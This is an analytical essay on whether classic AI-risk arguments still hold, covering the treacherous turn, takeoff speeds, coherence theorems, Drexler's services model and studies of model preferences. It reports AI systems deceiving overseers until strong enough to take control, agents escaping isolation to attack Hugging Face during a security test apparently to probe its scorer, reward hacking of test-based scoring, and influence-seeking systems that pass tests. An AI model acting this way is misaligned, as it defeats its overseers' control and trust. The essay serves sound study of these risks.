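The treacherous turn seems to depend more on a sudden jump. The reader who summarised the document argued that without one, people would see less capable systems try to deceive them and fail. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the weaker systems would try. In Bostrom's account, an AI behaves well while it is weak because it can tell that it would lose. People would see failed attempts first only if some systems overestimated themselves, or could form a plan but not hide it. At least a few such cases seem likely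 if AI passes through many intermediate levels of ability and many companies are running many systems, but a sudden jump could skip those levels.

A slow takeoff also makes the treacherous turn less worrying because it would distribute advanced AI more widely. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that many parties would probably have advanced AI, because companies would license their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. One system's treachery would then matter less, but even such a world could be at risk. Kokotajlo later described many powerful systems deciding together that the time had come to take control, as plotters do in a coup, which would not require any one system to leap ahead.

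### Two attempts to save the premise

Martin gave a more general reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who had said in a podcast interview that the old and new arguments had little in common apart from their conclusion. Martin thought this exaggerated the change. On his reading, the older argument about self-improvement shows that once an AI could outdo people at everything, including AI research, that would be enough to make progress extremely fast, and Christiano accepts this. Christiano had said in an interview that people working on alignment roughly agreed about what would happen after human-level AI and disagreed mainly about what would happen before it. Martin thought the mistake was to read an abstract argument about what a superhuman AI could do as a literal forecast that such an AI would appear suddenly in a world without any others.

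Bostrom's definitions give this some support. He sorted takeoffs by how long they last, and his equation for the growth of intelligence produces smooth curves, so someone could accept it without expecting a discontinuity.

Garfinkel objected that when Yudkowsky debated takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson, both men already expected growth to become much faster. They disagreed about how sudden and extreme the change would be, and whether it would happen in one place. If the increase is unlikely to be sudden and local, the older argument contains a false premise as well as some missing steps. Garfinkel seems right about the decisive lead, which depends on the point that Yudkowsky and Hanson disputed. Martin's reading fits self-improvement and the speed of the takeoff better, since those parts of the older argument do not require a sudden jump.

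The other way to keep the premise is to give it a lower probability. Some people think a jump is unlikely but still worth preparing for. A reader of Adamczewski's document described this attitude and distinguished it from acting on a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit, because these people would change their priorities if a jump came to seem even less likely.

The reply is stronger than it sounds, because even Christiano, the best-known opponent of the sudden-jump view, didn't rule a jump out. In the 2021 discussions he gave a 10–20% chance to the kind of world Yudkowsky imagined, and most people would take precautions against a disaster much less likely than that. But if a sudden jump has a 15% chance, the scenarios that need one can add at most 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome would need another argument for the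 remaining 85%, in which no jump happens.

### The case against a jump

Christiano's basic argument is that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a good one. If a technology works well after a year of effort, a slightly worse version probably worked a few weeks earlier. So before an AI can double the economy in a year, a weaker one should be able to make it grow by 50%, and Christiano expected years between the two. The weaker AI would already have transformed the world by the time the stronger one arrived.

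Martin thought there were two kinds of exception. The first can occur when few people are working on a problem, so that a small team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession, as the Wright brothers did with powered flight. The second can occur when physics imposes a threshold. A nuclear chain reaction doesn't happen until many pieces are in place, so the first bomb was far more powerful than any earlier explosive. Guns followed a more typical path. Early ones were worse than crossbows, and they improved through a long series of separate inventions. AI attracts too much money to fit the first kind of exception, and Martin concluded that a jump would need something like the nuclear threshold.

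Garfinkel questioned whether a single machine would suddenly gain every human ability. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he described AI taking over one task after another while individual systems gradually became more general and more independent. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it might already be far better than people at most of it, and many other extremely capable systems would also exist. The interview page also lists his document *On Classic Arguments for AI Discontinuities*.

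AI Impacts collected the reasons people had given for expecting a jump near AGI and found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. One reason was that software is easy to copy, so there could be millions of AGIs soon after the first. Copying could make an existing jump much more important, but it is hard to see how it could create one. All software is easy to copy, and a new audio player doesn't transform the world when millions of people install it, because it replaces one that was slightly worse.

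Another reason to expect a jump is that intelligence may rest on a single simple idea, so that whoever finds it gains everything at once. AI Impacts replied that people have discovered many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. To expect one here, someone would have to show that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, and that such inventions tend to cause jumps. The group also considered the idea that AGI will be so new in kind that it starts at a high level on some important measure with no earlier trend. It replied that a really important new ability should also show up in older, broader measures that do have trends, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

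All these answers rely on the claim that discontinuities are rare. AI Impacts tested this claim by looking for discontinuities in the history of technology. The researchers, including both Grace and Kokotajlo, gathered suggestions of sudden progress from their own knowledge, online searches and the public. For each suggestion they chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures. They then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each departure from the trend represented. They judged a departure "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

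A study of 38 trends in about 21 areas found 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Most were in trends too irregular for anyone to be sure the discontinuity was real. Only ten events caused discontinuities that were both robust and larger than a hundred years. They include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons (about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight) and the discovery of a ceramic that became superconducting at an unexpectedly high temperature. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity.

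The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treated this figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. On average, a trend had 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or about a 2% chance of one in any twenty years, but such discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. Grace later wrote that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

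Most of the discontinuities were in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Sixteen such trends contained 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six others tracked roughly how well a product did its job, and they contained two, neither of them large. Christiano's argument predicts something like this, because people work harder on how well a product does its job than on its size. The height of the tallest building, for example, can jump because one rich client wants a tower. The general ability of AI systems seems closer to the second group, but six trends is a small sample.

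The study also covered two cases from AI, and neither contained a ten-year discontinuity. One was the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 helped start the deep learning boom. AlexNet was well ahead of its competitors, but the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

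### Yudkowsky's case for a threshold

Yudkowsky did not dispute that most technologies improve smoothly, but he thought AI would be different. He had explained why in 2008, in a passage that Martin quotes. People use their brains to improve technology, but the technology doesn't improve their brains. An AI that rewrites its own thinking could use each improvement to help find the next. Yudkowsky argued that this process should either soon stop, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, or keep accelerating. Steady, moderate growth would require the difficulty of finding improvements to rise at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason why it should.

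Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself lets it find k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.5, the first improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...). If k is 0.9, the total is ten, and if k is 0.99, it is a hundred. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Physicists describe nuclear chain reactions in almost the same way, and early writers on the intelligence explosion often compared the two.

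The same arithmetic also supports Christiano's view. If k rises gradually, people will see self-improvement multiply their efforts by two, then by ten, then by a hundred, before it runs away. The threshold will surprise them only if k skips the values just below 1 or passes through them very quickly. So the chain reaction alone doesn't imply the discontinuity Yudkowsky expects, and he also needs a reason to think the crucial abilities arrive together.

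Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA but have no science or industry. To Yudkowsky, this gap suggested that general intelligence might have a critical threshold, beyond which it becomes far more powerful. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, and the skills that make humans so powerful mattered little for that. A few simple changes could therefore have a huge effect on abilities that evolution had barely selected for. AI companies, however, are trying to make their systems useful, so he argued that they would not leave such easy gains untouched for long.

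By 2017 Yudkowsky was relying less on self-improvement and preferred to speak of "capability gain", the general question of how much more powerful a system becomes when it gets more resources and optimisation. He mentioned Go programs, which had recently improved impressively fast without redesigning themselves.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question in 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the debate as long and indirect, ending with a few hours in the same chat channel. Yudkowsky went through, in writing, Christiano's 2018 post, which had revived some of Hanson's old arguments. He started with its claim that a slow takeoff means AI will have a larger impact sooner, and he thought it disingenuous to put the disagreement that way.

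One of his examples was the start-up, which sometimes succeeds where large firms with far more money have failed. He suggested that a small group might find the key to AGI in the same way. Christiano answered that such successes account for very little technological progress. When a goal is obviously valuable, many people work on it, and in fields with a lot of spending most progress is gradual. He allowed exceptions where somebody could give a good reason, as physicists could have done for nuclear weapons, but he had not heard a comparable reason for AI.

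A reader of the debate objected that Christiano's rule depends on how broadly one defines a field. Hardly anyone was working on powered aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but plenty of people were working on flight, including balloons and airships. If a small group discovers a new technique and builds AGI with it, a defender of the rule could always say afterwards that the technique was an uncrowded field. Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in important fields people notice it, invest in it and can see it catching up well before it overtakes.

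Yudkowsky also gave a lot of weight to regulation, which could keep a useful AI from having much effect on the economy. If he is right, world output might fail Christiano's test even though AI had improved steadily for years, much as it does in the table above.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, traced the disagreement to different ideas of what AGI will be. He compared it to an argument about nuclear bombs between two people who don't yet understand nuclear physics. One imagines a better kind of TNT and the other a small sun, so they expect very different improvements. They can't learn which picture is right by studying past technologies. Martin similarly thought that the historical record put a burden of proof, though not an enormous one, on those who expect a jump, and that the rest depended on how intelligence works.

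### How fast AI has improved up to 2026

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* presents lessons from a draft report for Open Philanthropy that models takeoff in detail. The model assumes that capabilities rise continuously with computing power and better algorithms, so it can be used to estimate how fast a continuous takeoff might be, but it isn't evidence that takeoff will be continuous.

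Measurements of real systems have also improved a good deal since 2021. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled about every 89 days, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. (METR later made a correction that lowers the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

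Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reported that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. On this index, progress sped up once and then stayed close to its new rate.

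This is strong evidence that AI can improve quickly, but not evidence of a jump in AI Impacts' sense. The time horizon doubled nearly six times from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That would have taken a little over three years at the average pace since 2019, and it took about two and a half, so GPT-5 arrived less than a year ahead of that pace.

Alarming jumps could still happen below AI Impacts' ten-year limit. At one doubling every 196 days, ten years of progress is more than eighteen doublings, or roughly a 400,000-fold increase. A jump a hundredth of that size could still give one company an overwhelming advantage. Measuring jumps in years of progress works well for ships and bridges, but in a field that moves this fast it will miss some that would matter a great deal.

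Both trends also follow the best models available, whoever makes them. They don't show how far the leading company is ahead of the next, which determines whether it has a decisive strategic advantage, and they don't measure world output, which Christiano's test is about. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so a sharp change among the best models would now be difficult to see.

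There are also signs that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although the company used its own models to make the ratings. *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, September 2026) described a paper by more than twenty researchers. According to some tentative extrapolations in the paper, by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months.

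If these figures are roughly right, they support the older argument's claims that AI would help to build better AI and that progress could become very fast, which Christiano never denied. They also fit his expectation that AI would help only a little at first. Yudkowsky's threshold is harder to test, because the trend would look smooth before reaching it, just as it would if there were no threshold.

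## Explicit goals and utility functions

Ngo and Barnett thought that another part of the older argument had lost support besides the sudden jump: its account of what a very capable machine would be trying to do. In that account the machine maximises an explicit goal, an idea that combines three claims:

- Designers will write the machine's goal down, and the machine will pursue what they wrote.
- Any sufficiently capable agent must act as if it maximised a utility function, whether or not anyone wrote one.
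- Designers can build a machine's abilities separately from its goal, so a brilliant machine may have a foolish goal.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Most of the published dispute was about whether capable agents must act as if they maximised utility, because that claim seemed to follow from mathematics. If it did, engineers could not avoid the danger by choosing a different design.

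### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley. It will pay $50 to move from any of these cities to the one it prefers. It starts in San Francisco with $600 and pays $50 to go to San Jose, $50 to go to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It is back where it started with $150 less, and since its preferences haven't changed, it repeats the circuit until it runs out of money after the fourth.

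Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Yudkowsky used much the same example to argue that a highly capable agent would not have such preferences, because it would notice the waste and correct it.

An agent that ranks the cities in a fixed order is safe from this trap, because each move it pays for takes it up the ranking and it stops at the top. But many choices involve chance, and to decide which risks are worth taking, the agent needs numbers as well as a ranking. Suppose Berkeley has a utility of 10, San Jose 6 and San Francisco 0. A coin toss between Berkeley and San Francisco is worth 5 on average, so the agent would rather have San Jose for certain. If the chance of Berkeley rises to 70%, the gamble is worth 7 and the agent takes it. This average, with each utility weighted by its probability, is called the expected utility.

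In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit this pattern. They considered an agent choosing between lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. They proved that one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
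- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

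Applying the theorem to advanced AI requires two further assumptions. The first is that an agent violating any of the theorem's conditions can end up with a certain loss, and the second is that a capable agent would avoid such losses. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructed money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. The argument for continuity is weaker. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk, which is peculiar but doesn't guarantee a loss.

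A capable agent might also not fix a flaw in its preferences. Searching for flaws takes time and computing power, and a flaw does no harm if nobody ever offers the agent the series of trades that exploits it. According to Riley Harris's summary of *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects every step of the argument: that AI will always avoid exploitation, that avoiding it requires maximising expected utility, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would let people predict what it does.

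### Shah's twitching robot

The best-known objection came in December 2018 from Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he argued that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't predict anything about an AI's behaviour from knowing that it maximises one.

His proof takes one line. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action the agent might take next. Then define:

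U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

Imagine a robot whose motors respond to random numbers, so that it twitches once a second. After a day it has made 86,400 twitches and scored 86,400 points. Any other sequence of movements would have scored less. The robot has therefore maximised a utility function perfectly, although it wasn't trying to do anything. Nobody can pump money out of it either. (The formula needs one repair if the robot might stop working. Otherwise a robot maximising these points could make one wrong move to prevent a breakdown and collect more points later. One can fix this by giving it nothing for any step after its first wrong move.)

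Shah saw no reason in principle why a twitching robot couldn't be intelligent. It might contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its movements. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about what engineers choose to build, and the argument he was criticising was meant to hold without relying on such facts.

He made a similar point about convergent subgoals such as acquiring resources. Omohundro's argument for them starts with a system that already has goals, and the twitching robot has none. Also, not every small mistake in a utility function is dangerous. For example, a function that assigns 1 to some histories of the world and 0 to all others might mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, which would do little harm. People who fear slightly wrong utility functions mean ones that get a broad concept wrong,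 such as whether people want their experiences to be real.

Shah also considered a world without chance. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern probabilities, so little would remain except transitivity, the condition that an AI which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It would be very strange if one could deduce a threat to humanity from that.

Shah thought people might well build AI systems with goals for reasons unrelated to the theorem, and he discussed those reasons in his next post. He did not mean his argument to show that advanced AI would be safe. Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had claimed only that expected utility is the right way to describe an agent if it pursues goals, not that intelligence implies goals. Shah answered that, whatever Yudkowsky had intended, many people had taken the stronger claim from his talks and essays.

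One could try to rescue the theorem by requiring that agents care only about states, meaning how the world is at a particular moment, and not about whole histories. Ngo examined this idea two months later in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Under this restriction, the agent in the money pump seems to have paid $150 to end up where it started, whereas an agent that can care about histories may enjoy round trips and think $150 a fair price for one.

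Ngo found that the restriction excludes sensible goals. For example, an author may want to write a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years. There may be no single moment with enough evidence to settle whether the author succeeded, because the records may be missing or false. The restriction also doesn't rule out the traveller's round trip, because the traveller comes back to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the trip. Strictly speaking, this is a new state, which the traveller may value differently.

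People ignore such differences because they consider them unimportant, but no theorem requires an AI to agree. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead ask how goal-directed a system is, which is an openly subjective question. He later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had used, but he stood by the broad argument.

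### A pressure towards goals

Shah's critics mostly accepted the proof but disputed its importance. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called the argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals.

One possible connection is that pointless behaviour can be very hard to build. An agent with an arbitrary response to every possible history would need a table listing all those responses. If it makes one of ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^100 possible histories after a hundred steps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store the table. An agent that pursues a goal needs only the goal and a method of planning. The storage limit rules out most of the agents Shah's formula covers, but not the twitching robot, since a few lines of code can produce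 random twitches.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued that coherence creates a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she meant consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is a weaker conclusion than the one Shah had attacked. For example, a robot might twitch because it has dozens of weak, conflicting urges. Each urge undoes the work of the others, so the robot gets less of everything it wants than it could. It therefore has a reason to settle its conflicts, and the more of them it settles, the more it resembles an agent with one consistent goal. Its designers might also settle them, because a machine that keeps undoing its own work is a poor product.

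The pressure towards coherence may be weaker than it looks from outside. The traveller going round in circles thinks every $50 is well spent. To persuade it that it is losing, someone has to convince it that the money matters more than the three improvements it bought, and nothing in its own preferences implies this. Even if it decides to make its preferences consistent, it can do so by dropping any one of the three, and its final city depends on which one it drops. So coherence may push an agent towards having some consistent goal without making any particular goal, dangerous or harmless, more likely.

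In 2026 a commenter on Shah's post gave a different reason for expecting AI systems to have goals. Developers train many of these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that score well. If the score depends on results, a system that goes in circles scores badly, and training removes that behaviour. As an example, the commenter cited AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI security test in July 2026. Systems with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been very unlikely to do this. METR (August 2026), which investigated the agents' behaviour, thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked.

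Another commenter replied that this was a good argument and that it supplied what Shah had said was missing. An AI may care about outcomes because people train it on outcomes. But then the evidence comes from how people train AI, and the theorem adds little. That seems right, and it narrows the older claim. A mathematical result would have covered every capable machine, while an argument from training covers only systems that developers train on outcomes. Systems trained in other ways might not care about them.

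### Agents that cannot compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further than Shah in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI risk had often cited theorems as showing that any agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available strategy in some way and better in none. Thornley examined these theorems and reported that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't concern such strategies, and Cox's theorem is about beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns such strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

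Thornley doubted the completeness condition. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. More likely, they would still have no preference, because they can't compare the two precisely enough. Thornley called this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so it does not count as maximising expected utility.

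Agents like this can fall victim to a money pump. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, trades them for the album, and then trades the album for the egg alone. It has no preference between the options in either trade, but it ends up a dollar poorer. Its preferences didn't require it to make either trade, though, and Thornley proposed that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent following this rule would keep the album when offered the egg alone, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and dollar it gave up.

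Thornley showed that an agent following this rule is safe from every money pump of this kind and never has to act against its own preferences. He assumed that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, can predict its own later choices and has no circular preferences.

In the exchange that followed, Shah objected to the title. He proved a small theorem of his own about an agent that states how much it would pay to move from one possible world to another. If nobody can pump money out of the agent, its preferences aren't circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having non-circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. They agreed on most of the mathematics. Shah thought Thornley's doubts about completeness repeated Shah's own point that nothing forces an AI to have preferences at all. He also thought it unfair to accuse writers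 of a mistake for not listing every assumption when describing a theorem in ordinary English.

One critic compared Thornley's agents to rocks, which nobody can exploit because they don't want anything, and asked for an example of something powerful that has gaps in its preferences and still steers the future. Thornley replied that the comparison is wrong because a rock can be described as indifferent between everything, and indifference satisfies completeness. Another reader suggested that an agent with one gap would be almost the same as one that maximises expected utility. Thornley agreed, but said an agent with many gaps might behave quite differently. *Let's look for coherence theorems* later stated the disputed claim more precisely and argued that it is false in general.

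Thornley has shown that a capable agent could have gaps in its preferences, so the "must" in the older claim is wrong. He has not shown that training will produce such agents, or that they would keep their gaps in competition with others. The possibility still matters to designers, because an AI with a gap between being switched off today and next year might not give up anything to delay its shutdown, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility usually will.

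### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputed the claim that designers will write down a goal for one powerful machine. In January 2019, when he was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, he published a long report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that advanced AI would probably arrive as a large collection of services, each performing a certain kind of task. A translation service, for example, needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but it only has to produce a translation and then stop.

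Drexler expected these services to become more capable. Some of them would do AI research, and together they would build better services, so recursive self-improvement could happen across a whole industry without any single system rewriting itself. People could eventually have superhuman help with every task, including developing new services, and there might still be no machine with a plan for the world. Each service would have limits on the time and resources it could use. Such limits are hard to express in a utility function over states, as Ngo noted, because they concern how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself.

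The best reply to Drexler is that companies have an economic reason to turn a set of services into an agent. Somebody has to divide a large job into tasks, pass results from one service to the next and notice when the plan has stopped making sense. People doing this work are slow and expensive compared with the services, so a company saves time and wages by letting an AI system run the whole job. Shah's second route to goal-directed AI, in which people are especially likely to build it, relies on incentives like these.

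By 2026 both Drexler and his critics had been partly right. An ordinary conversation with a language model is much like one of Drexler's services, since the model answers and stops. But one general model does the translating, programming and planning that he expected separate services to do, and developers now also run such models as agents on tasks that would take a person many hours. The break-in at Hugging Face shows another weakness in relying on limits, which is that limiting each system does not limit what many of them do together. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

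Nobody wrote a utility function for these models. Their developers first train them to predict text and then adjust them using human ratings, written principles and automatically scored tasks. Taken literally, the older claim about written goals has so far been wrong for the leading systems. This removes one reason to expect them to pursue goals. Shah thought a system with an explicitly written utility function probably would pursue goals, because a function short enough to write down has to be fairly simple.

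Something close to the claim still holds for automatic scoring. A program that checks whether an AI's code passes a set of tests is an explicit objective, and it can be wrong in the same way as Bostrom's instruction to please the sponsor. If the AI can pass the tests without solving the problem, training will reward it for doing so. But the scorer is part of the training process, and the AI may end up with a different objective.

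### Can a brilliant machine get its goal last?

In his 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel repeated his complaint that in the older argument the machine becomes capable first and gets its goal afterwards. He accepted the orthogonality thesis, but it is only about what kinds of mind are possible. It doesn't show that separate processes produce a machine's intelligence and its goal.

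In machine learning, a system's ability and its goal would tend to improve together, because the same feedback usually produces both. Suppose a company wants a robot to clean houses. It can't first make the robot very good at housework and decide afterwards what counts as a clean house, because the robot learns housework from feedback about clean houses. If the company can't yet specify that the robot must not throw away the owner's letters, people probably won't buy the robot, and the company will work on the problem before it builds a more powerful version.

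Garfinkel's description fits some kinds of training better than others. Today's large language models get most of their knowledge from predicting text. The stage that gives them a character, and trains them to be helpful, honest and harmless, comes later and usually takes much less computing power. Developers can turn the same underlying model into a polite assistant or something that readily gives dangerous advice. In that respect, goals and abilities are easier to separate than Garfinkel's description suggests, although predicting text also teaches a model a great deal about what people value. The long reinforcement learning that now follows is closer to his description, because it increases ability and shapes aims at the same time.

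Garfinkel's other objection was to reasoning from the number of possible goals. Defenders of the older argument often say that only a tiny fraction of the goals a superintelligence could have are good for people, so the one it gets will almost certainly be bad. Garfinkel compared this to worrying about the windows on an aeroplane. If a plane has a hundred windows that can each be open or closed, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations, and only one has every window closed. Flying at high altitude with an open window is dangerous, but nobody expects almost every plane to take off with one open, because engineers don't choose the combination at random.

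Alex Turner later made the counting argument more rigorous. He proved that in certain mathematical models, most possible reward functions have a best policy that keeps many options open, which resembles seeking power. A reward function that favours twitching is a rare exception. Garfinkel's objection applies here too, because the reward functions engineers use are not a random sample either.

The aeroplane comparison has a weakness, however, because engineers can look at a window, while developers mostly can't look at a model's goal. They see only how the model behaves in training, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour there. One should therefore count only the goals that fit everything the developers have seen, and the good ones might still be a minority. Even this count doesn't give a probability, because training may strongly favour some of those goals over others.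 Finding out which ones it favours requires studying trained systems.

### Do current models have stable preferences?

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models have anything like a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) gave models many pairs of outcomes, each described in a sentence, and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included sums of money, political changes and events affecting the AI itself. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first. They then looked for the utilities, with some random variation around each, that best reproduced the choices.

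The larger models gave more consistent answers. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models this happened less than 1% of the time. More capable models' preferences between lotteries also matched expected utility more closely. On open questions, rather than choices between two options, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

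Some of the preferences were unpleasant. The researchers estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it valued one life in Japan about as highly as ten in the United States. No developer would have written that down as a goal, so if the estimate is accurate, it illustrates how a model could acquire consistent values that nobody chose.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in the form of a question could greatly change the preferences models expressed. In its test case, the ranking of lives, much of the apparent ranking disappeared when the model was allowed to answer that it had no preference. Thornley's distinction between indifference and a preferential gap explains why this matters. If a model has to pick one of two options, its preferences will look complete even if it can't compare them. To detect a gap, researchers would have to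 add a dollar to one option and see whether the choice changes.

The questions were also hypothetical. A model that consistently gives the same answer about a distant lottery may not act on that answer when it is working on a task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema, Sleight and colleagues (2026) studied how models fail at tasks. They gave a model the same problem many times and divided its errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. They defined incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

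The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. On all of them, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors were. Within one family of models, the larger ones became more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest, where they were sometimes less coherent. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. Larger networks learned what to aim at faster than they learned to approach it reliably. The researchers concluded that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

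The incoherence measure can mislead because it is a ratio, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 50, with 40 from bias and 10 from variance. Its incoherence is 20%. A larger model has an error of 5, with 2 from bias and 3 from variance. Its incoherence is 60%, even though its variance is less than a third as large and it does the job far better. A model can therefore score as more incoherent while becoming more reliable in every way a user would notice. A large bias also doesn't show that a model has a goal. A model that always makes the same arithmetic mistake has a large bias but may not be pursuing anything.

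An earlier version of the idea, in a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, had a related problem. He had asked people to rank animals, machines and organisations by intelligence and by coherence, and they tended to judge the more intelligent ones less coherent. Critics noticed that a thermostat came out as extremely coherent. A thermostat is very predictable, but people don't worry that it will pursue dangerous goals.

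The results of *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are compatible, since a model could answer short questions consistently and still become incoherent during a long task. The long tasks matter more for the older argument, because a treacherous turn requires sustained action. But an agent can do damage in a single attempt without being coherent over a lifetime or even consistent between attempts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sustained a joint effort for about three days.

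## The arguments that came forward instead

If no AI leaps far ahead of the rest and nobody writes down its goal, a catastrophe would have to happen some other way. From 2019 onwards, several writers described how it might. Some kept Bostrom's claim that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals but changed most of the rest of his scenario. Others described dangers from AI systems that do exactly what their owners want.

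### Christiano's two failures

Christiano (2019) began *What failure looks like* with the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He thought this picture was probably wrong and told two other stories, adding that none of the worries in them was new.

His first story is about measurement. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because nobody can quickly score the result. In the same way, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase an investor's wealth on paper than the investor's real control over resources. The argument goes roughly like this:

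1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and badly for other goals.
2. Machine learning will make trial and error far more powerful, while human reasoning stays about as good as it is now.
3. Companies, police forces and governments will rely on machine learning more and more, because those that don't will fall behind.
4. What they measure will gradually come apart from what people want.
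5. Correcting the measures will become too complicated for people, so they will hand that job to AI systems, which will also aim at something measurable.
6. People will therefore lose the ability to steer society.

For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints. At first this improves policing, but later the easiest way to lower the number is to hide failures and pressure people not to complain. Christiano thought there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. He called this "going out with a whimper".

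The story keeps the older argument's claim that human values are hard to specify, without relying on a sudden takeoff. It includes explicit goals of a sort, such as profit or a low crime figure, but these belong to institutions, and no single machine has to maximise one of them across the whole future.

His second story is about AI systems that want influence:

1. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well.
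2. Once systems understand the world well enough, some of them will seek influence. These will score well, because doing good work is a good way to gain influence.
3. Tests can't reliably distinguish them from systems that only want to do the job.
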